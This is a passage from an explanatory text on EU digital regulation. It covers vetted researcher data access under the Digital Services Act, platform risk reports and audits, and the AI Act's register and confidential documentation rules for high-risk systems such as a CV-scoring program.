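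If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request". The request specifies the data, how the platform must provide it, and the start and end dates for access. A summary goes on the public portal. The platform must also supply whatever the researcher needs to understand the data, such as codebooks, which explain what each variable means. It may not add rules about storage, deletion or analysis software that could hinder the research, unless the request mentions them.

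The platform can ask the coordinator to change the request on the grounds that it has no access to the data, or that providing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose another way of meeting the request. If it disagrees with the coordinator's answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the coordinator may decline to take part and is not bound by the outcome.

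| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application | Coordinator where the platform is established | 80 working days, with extensions |
| Request for changes | Platform | 15 days |
| Decision on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Request for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choice of mediator and start of mediation | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
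| Mediation | Coordinator and platform | At most 40 working days |

If everyone uses the full time allowed, these steps take 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, not counting public holidays. Without mediation, they take just under five months. There is no fixed maximum, because the coordinator can extend the first step if it gives reasons and a new date. The platform can also go to court at any point, and the table leaves out the time the platform needs to deliver the data.

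The coordinator chooses the means of access based on how sensitive the data is. A researcher might download monthly totals through an API. For individual viewing histories, the coordinator can insist on a secure processing environment, a protected server where the researcher analyses the data without receiving a copy. She logs in under her own name and sees only the data that the request covers, and the server records each visit. The platform or a third party may run the server. One reason to prefer a third party is that a platform running the server could presumably learn what its critics are looking for.

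### A request for TikTok's data

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe one of the first applications. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Hidden influencer marketing and political live streams had apparently given some candidates an unfair advantage. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks.

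The team asked for posts with particular hashtags and from particular accounts. These were public, but faults in TikTok's research API made them hard to collect. The team also wanted unpublished data, including how people had shared posts outside TikTok, which posts users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its community standards. The reported posts and the guidelines could have helped the team compare the platform's rules with its decisions.

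The researchers applied for TikTok's data through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. TikTok is established in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decided the application. It rejected it on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. The regulator found that the applicants had not proved their affiliation, had said too little about their commercial independence and had not shown that they could keep the data secure. It also found that they had not adequately justified the data and periods they wanted, or explained what they would publish given the need to protect personal data. Of the seven criteria, the regulator raised no objection on only two, the funding and the purpose of the research.

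The applicants worked full-time at universities, so their affiliation should have been easy to prove, but some of their documents were in neither English nor Irish, the only languages the Irish regulator accepts. They had also expected Dutch administrative law to apply because they filed in the Netherlands. They learned that the procedure was Irish and that the Dutch coordinator's opinion was not binding.

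Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared the security and data management plans as they would for a research grant, but a coordinator makes a legal decision that someone may challenge in court. They now advise researchers to treat the application as their university's rather than their own, and to involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A team from several universities may need a contract that sets out who is liable if data leaks. Goanta and Iamnitchi also advise against applying unprepared, because a weak application adds to a long queue.

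Two of the team had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on this procedure, so researchers with less experience will probably find it harder still. However, the team applied before the Dutch and Irish coordinators had issued much of their guidance, and later applicants can avoid some of its mistakes. The Irish regulator can also help, because the *Broadcasting Act 2009* lets it demand more information before it decides. When a document is in the wrong language, that is a better response than rejecting the application.

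### Why most requests go to Ireland

Many large technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, and the DSA gives the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, the final decision on applications for their data. When its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) appeared, the regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services. Those 15 included all seven that researchers most wanted to study, among them TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X.

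The survey ran from March to May 2025 and drew 116 responses. Of these researchers, 103 planned to apply within a year, and they expected to submit 602 applications in total, or nearly six each. The number is high partly because each platform needs its own application, so a study of one election on five platforms requires five. They expected to submit 448 of the applications in the first six months, including 317 for platforms established in Ireland, which would have brought the Irish regulator about twelve a week.

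The regulator recruited respondents through research networks and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample is not representative, and 28 percent of respondents worked in Ireland. The regulator calls the figures indicative, but they turned out to be far too high. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), coordinators in all member states together had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the procedure opened. That is about a ninth of the number these 103 respondents alone had planned for the first six months.

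Asked what might stop them from applying, 58 percent of respondents named a lack of secure funding, 47 percent the application process and 45 percent the compliance requirements. These obstacles may explain the low number. Even so, researchers do not seem content with what they can already get. Of the 27 respondents who had used a platform's own access program, two received everything they asked for, sixteen received part of it and nine did not get the data they wanted.

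None of the applications had succeeded by the autumn, so no platform had had to deliver any data under the procedure. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note from about June 2026 by the Irish law firm Matheson, says that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet sent a platform a reasoned request. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a conference talk on 16 September in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that coordinators were going through several rounds of questions with applicants and that none had approved an application.

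By the date of Weller's talk, the usual 80 working days had passed even for applications from May, so the coordinators must have rejected them, extended the deadline or sent them back for more work. By December 2026, Coimisiún na Meán was on the third version of its guidance for applicants.

The number of services whose data researchers can apply for is still growing. In August 2026 the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms and ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reported that this brought the total to 28.

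### What counts as data

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that the lack of a definition benefits platforms, which treat data as anonymous, aggregated numbers in datasets they have already defined. This reading suits researchers who want to count posts, but not those who want to read moderators' instructions or study a few accounts closely. "Floating signifier" is the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word whose meaning rival groups compete to fix.

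McNally (2023) took a much broader view in *Submission to Call for Evidence*, written when the Commission was preparing the delegated act. She wanted researchers to have access to technical documentation, the data that platforms use to design and assess their algorithms, and even employees' "institutional memory". *Understanding Vetted Researcher Data Access under DSA Article 40.4*, a webinar notice from Coimisiún na Meán, lists her as its director of research. Coimisiún na Meán will decide most applications, but her role there does not commit it to her earlier position.

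TikTok's moderation guidelines would be a good test of whether Article 40 covers documents as well as datasets. On the platforms' view, the guidelines might fall outside it. But the preamble to the delegated act mentions data on "content moderation systems and processes", including changelogs, which suggests that the Commission meant to cover more than statistics. The preamble guides interpretation but doesn't create duties. Even on a generous reading, researchers probably cannot use the procedure to interview engineers, because what an employee remembers is hard to describe as data that a platform holds.

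Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. A researcher may suspect that TikTok internally labels some live streams as political, but she cannot know whether the label exists or what it is called, and she cannot easily show that she needs it. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help, but Weller finds them superficial so far. The European Commission states that researchers may request data missing from a catalogue, so a platform cannot limit requests by leaving things out. Weller recommends the work of Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, who has mapped what platforms are likely to store.

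### Trade secrets and security

Platforms opposed much of the procedure while the Commission was drafting it. According to Weller, they argued that researchers would handle sensitive data carelessly, although the companies sell such data themselves, as X did with public posts. Those sales do not refute the platforms' argument when researchers request private viewing histories or unreleased product tests.

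The delegated act makes a blanket refusal difficult. A platform that cites security or trade secrets must give evidence of the danger. The coordinator then considers how likely and how serious the harm is, and whether the arrangements for access already prevent it. The European Commission adds that commercial interests are a reason to provide data in a different way, not an automatic reason to refuse it.

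Suppose a researcher asks for the exact weights in a recommender, and the platform objects that competitors and spammers could exploit them. The coordinator could require her to work on a secure server and sign a confidentiality agreement. She could publish her finding that a higher weight for replies leads users to see more insults, without publishing the weights themselves. This arrangement, called qualified transparency, would serve most research purposes well.

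Like the Spanish court in the BOSCO case, the coordinators must weigh a specific danger rather than accept a general warning. They have yet to show how strictly they will do this, since a platform can object only after it receives a reasoned request. A platform may also go to court. Matheson notes that a platform that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all may have to appeal as soon as the reasoned request arrives, within a short time limit. It expects case law to develop quickly.

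### People who cannot apply

Journalists and independent researchers cannot become vetted researchers unless they also belong to a research organisation. EU copyright law defines this as an organisation whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes research, and which either works on a non-profit basis or has a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. Under the DSA's preamble, the term may include civil society organisations that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission. In the Irish survey, 12 percent of respondents worked for non-governmental organisations.

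A newsroom cannot easily avoid the rule by working with a university, because each person in the team needs an affiliation. The university's researchers could give journalists their published results, but not the data itself. ProPublica and Lighthouse Reports analysed the data themselves when they audited COMPAS and the Dutch welfare models, but neither newsroom would probably qualify.

The practical reason for the affiliation rule is that a university usually has a data protection officer and an ethics committee, and will still exist if something goes wrong after a researcher has left. But the fourth criterion already requires applicants to prove that they can protect the data. A non-profit that can prove this poses no more risk than a university that can, so the rule excludes some capable people for little extra safety. Researchers from outside the EU, however, may apply.

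### Results that others cannot check

Vetted researchers must publish their results, but they usually cannot publish the data. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to forbid sharing it with anyone outside the team, including journal reviewers. Reviewers could then examine the method and the code, but not whether a mistake in the data had produced the result. For extremely sensitive data, Goanta and Iamnitchi doubt that an ordinary journal article is suitable and suggest new forms of peer review.

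A second team could apply for the same data. The public summary of the original request would help, because it describes the data and the means of access. But the team would need its own approval, and the platform might delete some of the records before that approval came. A coordinator could reduce this problem by having the platform keep a fixed copy on a secure server, where another approved team could run the same code.

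Researchers also need to know whether the platform gave them everything. Instagram's and TikTok's official tools for public posts omitted much of what users saw, and gaps in unpublished data would be harder to notice. Weller therefore recommends combining the platform's unpublished data with data from other sources, such as scraping and records donated by users. If 500 volunteers supply their viewing histories and a fifth of the videos are missing from the platform's files, the researchers have good reason to question the rest of the files.

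### The case for strict vetting

The strongest reason for caution is the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2018 newspapers revealed that a Cambridge University academic had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Requiring a university affiliation would not alone have stopped him, but the rules on commercial independence, security and use of the data for a single approved project address what he did more directly.

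Platform data can be at least as sensitive. A person's viewing history may reveal an illness, a sexual orientation or a political conviction. In the Irish survey, 34 percent of researchers expected to request data that directly identifies people, and 53 percent expected to request pseudonymised data, which replaces names with codes but still counts as personal data under the GDPR. Only 39 percent had access to a secure processing environment. Researchers also make mistakes, as Rotterdam's officials did when they accidentally sent journalists real welfare records.

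Careful vetting also protects the researchers. If a coordinator approved a vague application, the platform could challenge the decision in court, and an early defeat could make later requests harder. Goanta and Iamnitchi support strict safeguards even though their own application was rejected. They say that, as citizens, they would be disappointed if anyone could obtain such data without those safeguards.

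These arguments apply fully to individual viewing histories but are much weaker for monthly totals or a moderation rulebook, which may contain no personal data. The delegated act lets coordinators consider this difference when they choose the means of access, and they could also do so when deciding how much proof of security to demand. The survey suggests that this would help many applicants, since 45 percent of respondents expected to request aggregated statistics and 55 percent wanted data on how platforms' systems or governance work.

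## Platform risk reports and audit reports: what the public can check

Anyone can read what the largest platforms publish about themselves, though most people will never qualify as vetted researchers. Every year, each very large platform must release an assessment of the risks it creates and an auditor's report on whether it follows the DSA. Platforms must also submit their content moderation decisions to a public database.

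### The yearly cycle

Under Article 34, a platform must examine at least once a year which "systemic risks" arise from its design or use. ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) lists illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors and health. The platform must consider how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affect these risks and, under Article 35, take reasonable measures against them. The platform writes the assessment itself, so the published report is a form of disclosure.

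Article 37 also requires the platform to hire an outside organisation to audit its compliance with the DSA, and to give the auditors all relevant data, access to its premises and answers to their questions. Hartmann and colleagues warn that such second-party audits can become "audit washing", in which auditors favour their clients' interests.

The DSA has several rules to keep auditors independent. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It must also have the technical skill to audit algorithms. But the platform still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

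If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to write an implementation report that explains how it will make them or why it won't. Under Article 42, it must publish the reports within three months of receiving the audit report. In another case of qualified transparency, it may remove confidential information and details that could endanger security or harm users from the public versions, but the Commission and the national coordinator receive the full text.

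The publication deadline depends on the audit, so the public may read a risk assessment long after the platform wrote it. Google released its August 2025 assessment that December, and its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) points out that the law allowed a later release.

### What the opinions mean

The auditor gives a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion on each obligation. If any of these opinions is negative, the overall opinion on the service must also be negative.

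Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) covers an audit by the accounting firm EY of 352 obligations across Google Search, YouTube, Google Maps, Google Play and Google Shopping. EY gave 21 negative opinions, so all five services failed overall. Google Shopping failed one obligation because its policy on product ratings lacked a summary. YouTube failed another because it had not published 24 of its 33 sets of terms in every official EU language.

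Google reasonably objects that this all-or-nothing rule misrepresents how well its services comply. Each service had about 70 audited obligations. If each obligation had an independent 6 percent chance of a negative opinion, a service would have about a 1.3 percent chance (0.94^70) of avoiding an overall failure. Readers learn much more from the individual findings than from the overall result.

In the 2024 round, all 19 audited services except Wikipedia received at least one negative opinion. In the 2025 round, 19 of the 23 services in scope failed overall, according to an article in Compact (2026) by staff of KPMG, one of the auditors. Stripchat passed, and Snapchat passed with comments. KPMG (2026) counted the individual opinions and found that the negative share fell from 11 to 6 percent. Its three categories of opinion add up to 100 percent, so they evidently exclude obligations on which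 the auditor gave no opinion.

### Reading the 2026 risk reports

The third round of reports appeared at the end of November 2026, though some platforms had yet to publish. Scott and Jahangir (2026) built a searchable library of the reports for the news site Tech Policy Press. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, they found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025.

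Outside readers can notice what a report plays down. X acknowledges that AI makes intimate fake images cheaper to produce, but mostly discusses images that people make elsewhere and post on X, even though the Commission is investigating X's own chatbot, Grok. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) found the same pattern in the 2025 reports, where platforms largely blamed outsiders, rather than their own design, for threats to elections.

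Figures are harder to check. TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70 percent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that covered all the AI-generated videos on TikTok, and the count alone does not show how many were missed.

### Pornhub's refusal to check ages

In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor. It argued that checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

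Pornhub asks people to declare that they are over 18, and any visitor can confirm that one click is enough. This is undisputed, but the company and its auditor disagree about whether a stricter check would do more good than harm.

Some evidence for Pornhub's view comes from the United Kingdom, where pornography sites have had to check ages since July 2025. Biometric Update's *Is age verification killing porn site traffic?* cites a reported 77 percent fall in Pornhub's British traffic, and data from the regulator Ofcom suggesting that about a third of users gave up pornography sites rather than prove their age. If both figures are right, many of the other visitors Pornhub lost probably moved to different sites. But some may have used software that made them appear to be abroad, and neither figure shows how many of the lost visitors were children.

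Pornhub's owner, Aylo, wants phones and computers, rather than websites, to check ages, so that only verified adults can unlock adult material. It has blocked Pornhub in France rather than check ages there, according to Biometric Update's *With age verification law back on in France, Aylo blocks Pornhub again*.

The Commission agreed with the auditor in March 2026, when it preliminarily found that Pornhub and three other sites had failed to protect minors, and that blurred pages and warnings did not make up for the one-click declaration. SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach* describes two measures that partly address Pornhub's objections. The Commission is testing an age verification app, and national authorities are acting together against smaller pornography sites that break the rules. There is a real risk that users will move to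 other sites, but that is a better reason to enforce age checks on every site than to exempt one of the largest.

FTI's opinion does not bind Pornhub. Only the Commission can fine it, up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Aylo, Pornhub's owner, told reporters that it shared the goal of protecting minors and that the Commission's findings were not final, according to The Star's *Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos charged with breaching EU tech rules, risk fines* (2026).

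Readers cannot find out how many minors use Pornhub, but they can weigh most of these arguments and look for omissions in the published text. The Digital Intimacy Coalition, a network that includes digital rights activists and sex workers, graded the risk assessments of Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos. MLex's *Porn platforms' risk assessments under EU digital law fall short, report says* (2026) reports that none fully met any of the coalition's nine criteria, partly because the platforms had not documented their methods. *Very large largely silent* (2026) criticises the same three platforms for discussing sexual content almost only as a source of harm and ignoring the freedoms at stake.

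### A finding about Google Maps

Article 27 requires Google to state the main parameters of the Google Maps community feed. In the 2025 audit, EY gave a positive opinion with one comment. It found that Google's terms and conditions listed all the parameters, but a page in its Transparency Centre referred only to "recommendations based on your preferences and past activities". EY wanted the page to name "recency", meaning how new a post is. Google agreed to review the wording.

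Anyone can compare the two texts to see whether Google has changed the page. A reader can judge that she could not have learned from the old phrase that newer posts rank higher. She could check whether they do with a few test accounts.

She has to trust EY that the list is complete. If the feed also favoured posts about businesses that buy advertisements, but Google had left this out and EY had missed it, she could not tell from the terms or the audit.

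Audit reports sometimes describe how the auditor checked. For the 2024 audit of YouTube, EY inspected the recommender's documentation and code and concluded that the main parameters matched Google's public description. In the passage quoted in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), EY does not identify the files it read or explain what counted as a match. EY also declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Even a reader who trusts EY therefore learns only that Google described the main parameters accurately, not whether the recommender spreads disinformation.

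### The database of moderation decisions

When a platform removes or restricts a user's content, it must send the user a statement of reasons. Article 24(5) requires it to submit that statement, without personal data, to a database run by the Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this revolutionary, because earlier transparency reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more.

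Each record in the DSA Transparency Database covers one moderation decision. According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), the record includes the type of content, whether the platform considered it illegal or merely against its terms, how far the decision was automated, and what the platform did, such as removing the post or showing it to fewer people. The platform also explains its decision in free text. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) reports that eight social networks submitted 353 million records in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day.

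The records do not include the content itself. If a platform automatically removed an image for nudity, the record does not show whether it was pornography or a photograph of a mother breastfeeding. Readers can count such removals but cannot judge whether they were right. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which assesses the record format and 25 real records, does not treat the missing detail as a defect, because the database exists to provide transparency at scale and must exclude personal data.

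Contradictions between a company's own disclosures are a more serious problem. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). X also recorded no automated decisions, although its reports indicated some. Researchers found these contradictions by comparing the public documents, but could not tell from them which disclosure was wrong.

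The format may be partly responsible for the problem. In 2023 it had no explicit way to show that a decision applied to a whole account rather than a single post, and *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* notes that the database does not suit platforms' reporting needs.

An auditor with access to Facebook's internal records could have investigated the contradiction. But in its 2024 audit of Facebook, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions, including Article 24(5).

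### Auditors who decline to judge

EY gave no opinion on those provisions because the Commission was investigating Facebook and might hold evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO recommends doing this in many such cases. Holznagel finds no basis for this approach in the DSA, since auditors can report on the evidence they have. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

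When FTI audited X in 2024, by contrast, it gave negative opinions on X's handling of systemic risks even though the Commission was investigating the same subject. For example, X had mentioned a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but never gave it to the auditors. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no opinion on the obligations under investigation.

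Albert acknowledges that the DSA doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor, and that other EU laws require rotation to protect independence. But a platform that can replace a critical auditor after one year can use that power to pressure the auditor, and the rules on fees and other services don't address this. An auditor can still reach a negative conclusion, as FTI did in its opinion on Pornhub during the investigation that the Commission opened in May 2025.

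### Who sets the standard

The DSA often uses vague words. For example, platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content and must handle complaints in a "timely" way. An auditor can judge compliance only after someone defines these words. Holznagel found that EY's audit of Facebook copied its criteria from the text of the law and added the company's own definitions where available. Under its contract with Meta, EY gave no legal interpretations. Facebook defined "timely" as within 72 hours and "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year.

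Auditors can partly defend judging platforms by the platforms' own standards, because the Commission's rules tell them to base their criteria on information from the platform, including the benchmarks it uses. Regulators had also given them little guidance on systemic risks, and auditors who made up their own standards might reach very different verdicts on similar platforms. But an auditor who relies on a platform's benchmarks may find only that the company meets the standard it set for itself. Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective if auditors set their own standards, but thinks this would help because disagreement among auditors, regulators and civil society could gradually clarify the law.

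Publishing the definitions is useful in either case. A reader who knows that Facebook allows itself 72 hours can argue that this is too slow, or time how long Facebook takes to handle her own complaint.

The limited testing is harder to defend. For example, X's auditors approved an advertising archive, although the Commission's staff found many faults in it simply by using it.

Outsiders usually cannot repeat auditors' tests, because they lack the internal records and the reports describe the methods only briefly. Platforms can argue that full publication would expose trade secrets and users' data, and that the Commission sees the complete reports. These reasons justify withholding the records, but not the number of cases tested or how the auditor chose them. Google's implementation report gives some of this detail. EY tested ten notices about illegal content that expert organisations had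 sent to YouTube, and found that YouTube had handled three too slowly.

Google's auditor, EY, asked Google to document the risk ratings for all five of its audited services well enough for an auditor to repeat them, and Google reports that it has done so. By the time it published its implementation report, Google had also corrected 18 of the 21 failings behind EY's negative opinions. Audits can therefore improve compliance, at least when the fault is simple, such as a missing translation.

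National regulators and the Commission also publish a yearly overview of systemic risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview for not showing which sources support which claims. The regulators adopted a second in July 2026.

The European Commission is reviewing the DSA and will take comments until 22 January 2027. Its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* names several provisions the review will cover, including complaint handling and codes of conduct, but does not mention audits.

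## High-risk AI systems: the public register and the confidential file

Unlike very large platforms, a firm that sells hiring software does not have to publish a report on itself every year, and outsiders cannot study its product by opening an account. The AI Act will require such a firm to disclose a little to the public and much more to an authority that must keep it confidential.

The Act reserves most of these duties for high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, hiring, credit, welfare, policing, migration and the courts. AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, also counts as high-risk.

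The warehouse company's CV-scoring program falls under hiring. The software firm is its provider, the organisation that develops and supplies it, and the warehouse company is its deployer. The main duties for high-risk systems start only on 2 December 2027, so this section describes what outsiders would see under the law as it stands.

### The entry anyone can read

Before selling the program, the software firm must register it in an EU database that the European Commission runs. The Commission's *Annex VIII* page, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, lists 13 fields. The right-hand column is invented.

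| Field | What the entry might contain |
|---|---|
| 1–3. Provider and its representatives | Names, addresses and contact details |
| 4. Trade name and identifier | The product's name, version 4.2 |
| 5. Intended purpose | "Scores CVs for warehouse jobs from 0 to 100" |
| 6. Data used and operating logic, in brief | "Compares work history and qualifications with those of past hires" |
| 7. Status | On the market |
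| 8–9. Certificate from an outside assessor | Empty |
| 10. Member states where it is available | Austria, Germany, Netherlands |
| 11. Declaration of conformity | The firm's signed statement that the program meets the Act's requirements |
| 12. Instructions for use | The full text |
| 13. Web address for more information | Optional |

Most of these fields show only that the program exists and who is responsible for it. Field 12 is the most useful because it contains the instructions, which must state how accurate the program is and describe foreseeable risks. A journalist could learn there that the program's choices matched the recruiters' in 84 percent of trial cases. But the provider has to report results for particular groups only "when appropriate", and it might not consider people with career gaps a group.

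The entry would not name the warehouse company, because private deployers do not have to register, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database. Yet the home page of the Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* describes "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU". The rejected applicant will depend on the company, which must tell her that it uses a high-risk system on her. The Act does not expressly require it to name the product, and without the name she may not find the entry.

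A city that used the same program would have to register that use, link it to the provider's entry and add summaries of its impact assessments for fundamental rights and data protection. The public would therefore learn more about a city's use of the program in hiring than about a company's.

### Police and migration systems

The public cannot see the entries for high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, these entries go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can access.

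Even the non-public section leaves out the description of the data and operating logic, the instructions for use and, when a police force registers its use of a system, the summaries of both assessments. A police force may have good reasons to hide from suspects how it analyses evidence, but those reasons do not explain why the supervisors' copy should omit a two-line description. The supervisors can demand the full documentation, but the entry gives them little help in deciding which system to examine first. Outsiders cannot see the section, so they cannot count the systems the police use.

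Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

### What the employer receives

Article 13 requires that the warehouse company receive instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that the program be transparent enough for recruiters to interpret a score and use it properly. This rule would have helped Barcelona's employment agency, whose supplier did not tell it how the platform ranked candidates. The agency might still not have learned the weights, because a supplier can explain what a score of 70 means without giving the formula.

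The company is also the only outsider who can compare the instructions with what happens to 9,000 real applicants a year, but it needs records to do so. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. However, the Act does not prescribe what a hiring program's log must contain, so a log may not include every score. A discrimination claim can also easily take longer than the six-month minimum.

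### What the authority can demand

A market surveillance authority is a national body that checks whether products on sale follow the law. Under the AI Act, it can demand the technical documentation, a file that the provider must prepare before selling the system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, including the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system is designed to optimise, where the training data came from, and how the provider labelled and cleaned it. The file must also contain signed test reports, accuracy figures for the groups of people the system will be used on, and known risks of discrimination.

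Suppose the rejected applicant complains to the authority. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may do so, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. An official opens the file and reads that the program counts the months an applicant worked in the past three years. The test reports compare men with women but don't cover career gaps.

The official then asks for the training and test data. The authority has a right to full access to these data where it needs them for its work, through a remote connection if appropriate. Of the 6,000 past applicants in the data, only 40 had been out of work for a year or more. Finally, she submits pairs of CVs that differ only in a thirteen-month gap and sees the eleven-point drop. Without looking at the code, she has learned about as much as the researcher who had white-box access.

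The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

This order makes sense for a trained model, since the journalists in Rotterdam learned far more from the data and the model file than from the training code. Article 74 does not mention the trained weights, but other EU law on market surveillance may help authorities examine them. It lets authorities obtain a sample of a product, even under a false identity, and reverse-engineer it, and the AI Act allows them to do this remotely.

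Examining the code only as a last resort is a worse idea for hand-written rules. Tests easily miss a condition that nobody would expect, as in the invented subsidy program, and an official whose tests find nothing wrong has no obvious reason to call them insufficient.

Testing for ethnic bias may leave another gap in the evidence. A provider usually needs to know people's ethnic origin to run such a test. The Act permits this under strict conditions, but the provider must not let other parties access the data and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. An authority that investigates two years later may therefore have a signed test report but be unable to repeat the test.

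The AI Office, rather than a national authority, will usually supervise a hiring tool that a very large platform builds into its service or that a company bases on its own general-purpose model. The Office is part of the Commission and also supervises the models. It must publish its decisions on breaches, including the company's name and any fine.

### Equality bodies

Article 77 opens the confidential file to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality body that handles discrimination complaints. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* counts 208 such bodies.

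An equality body investigating the warehouse company could ask for any documentation created under the Act that it needs for its work. Since July 2026, it has had to send such requests to the market surveillance authority, which gets the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. This adds a step, and the law requires only that the authority act "without undue delay", but the equality body deals with an office that should know what the file contains. It also keeps any power it has under other laws to question the company directly.

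If the documents are not enough to determine whether the program discriminates, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test, and the authority must involve it closely. This could matter a great deal to applicants, because the equality body understands discrimination law and could choose which groups to compare, such as parents returning from leave and people who never stopped working, while the authority provides the technical access.

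### A file that nobody may open

Article 78 requires everyone who receives such information under the Act to keep it confidential, and it protects trade secrets and source code in particular. This includes the equality body, which could act on what it learned but could not simply publish the provider's test reports. The authority will probably refuse a journalist's request for the file for the same reason.

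For most systems on the Annex III list, the provider assesses its own system and signs the declaration in field 11, and nobody outside the firm checks the file before the product goes on sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that biometric systems are currently the only ones on the list that may involve an outside assessor. Fields 8 and 9 are therefore empty for the hiring program, and a reader could mistake the provider's declaration for an outside assessor's approval.

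The declaration still has some value, because a firm that signs a false statement takes a legal risk, and having to write down how it tested for discrimination may make a firm notice that it hasn't done so. But the official in the example opened the file because an applicant complained, which applicants won't do if they don't suspect the program.

Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, judges the Act's qualified transparency fairly favourably. She argues that the Act gives authorities both access and the means to use it well, through requirements for technical and legal expertise, a duty of impartiality and the power to impose measures. In her view, much of the harm from AI was already illegal under older laws, but secrecy prevented authorities from proving it. Even a simple decision tree is a black box to outsiders if its owner withholds it, as the Dutch state did with SyRI.

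Söderlund also sees three weaknesses: providers mostly check themselves, national authorities have a very wide range of tasks, and many systems remain hard to understand even with full access. If an authority had ten specialists and each needed a month per system, it could examine 120 systems a year. If there were 3,000 systems on its market, examining each once would take 25 years.

She analyzes the law's text, since authorities had not yet used these powers on high-risk systems when she wrote. They still have not, because of the delay.

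### The AI Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744 (the AI Omnibus), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety parts of products. The European Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

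The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up their authorities. This is a fair point, since a provider can hardly prove that it meets a standard that does not exist yet. The delay formally covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the duty to register is in the fifth. But the first section defines high-risk systems, so providers will presumably wait until December 2027 to register.

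The transitional rule may limit outside scrutiny more than the delay does. The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the deadline. A system counts as already on the market if the provider sold the first copy of that type and model before the deadline. If the software firm sells one copy of its program on 1 December 2027, it can go on selling the same version to private employers for years without registering it or preparing a file. It isn't obvious whether retraining the program on newer hiring data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

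Smaller providers may also use a simplified form for the technical documentation. They must still cover all the required subjects, so the effect depends on how much detail the Commission requires in the form.

### Systems that providers declare not high-risk

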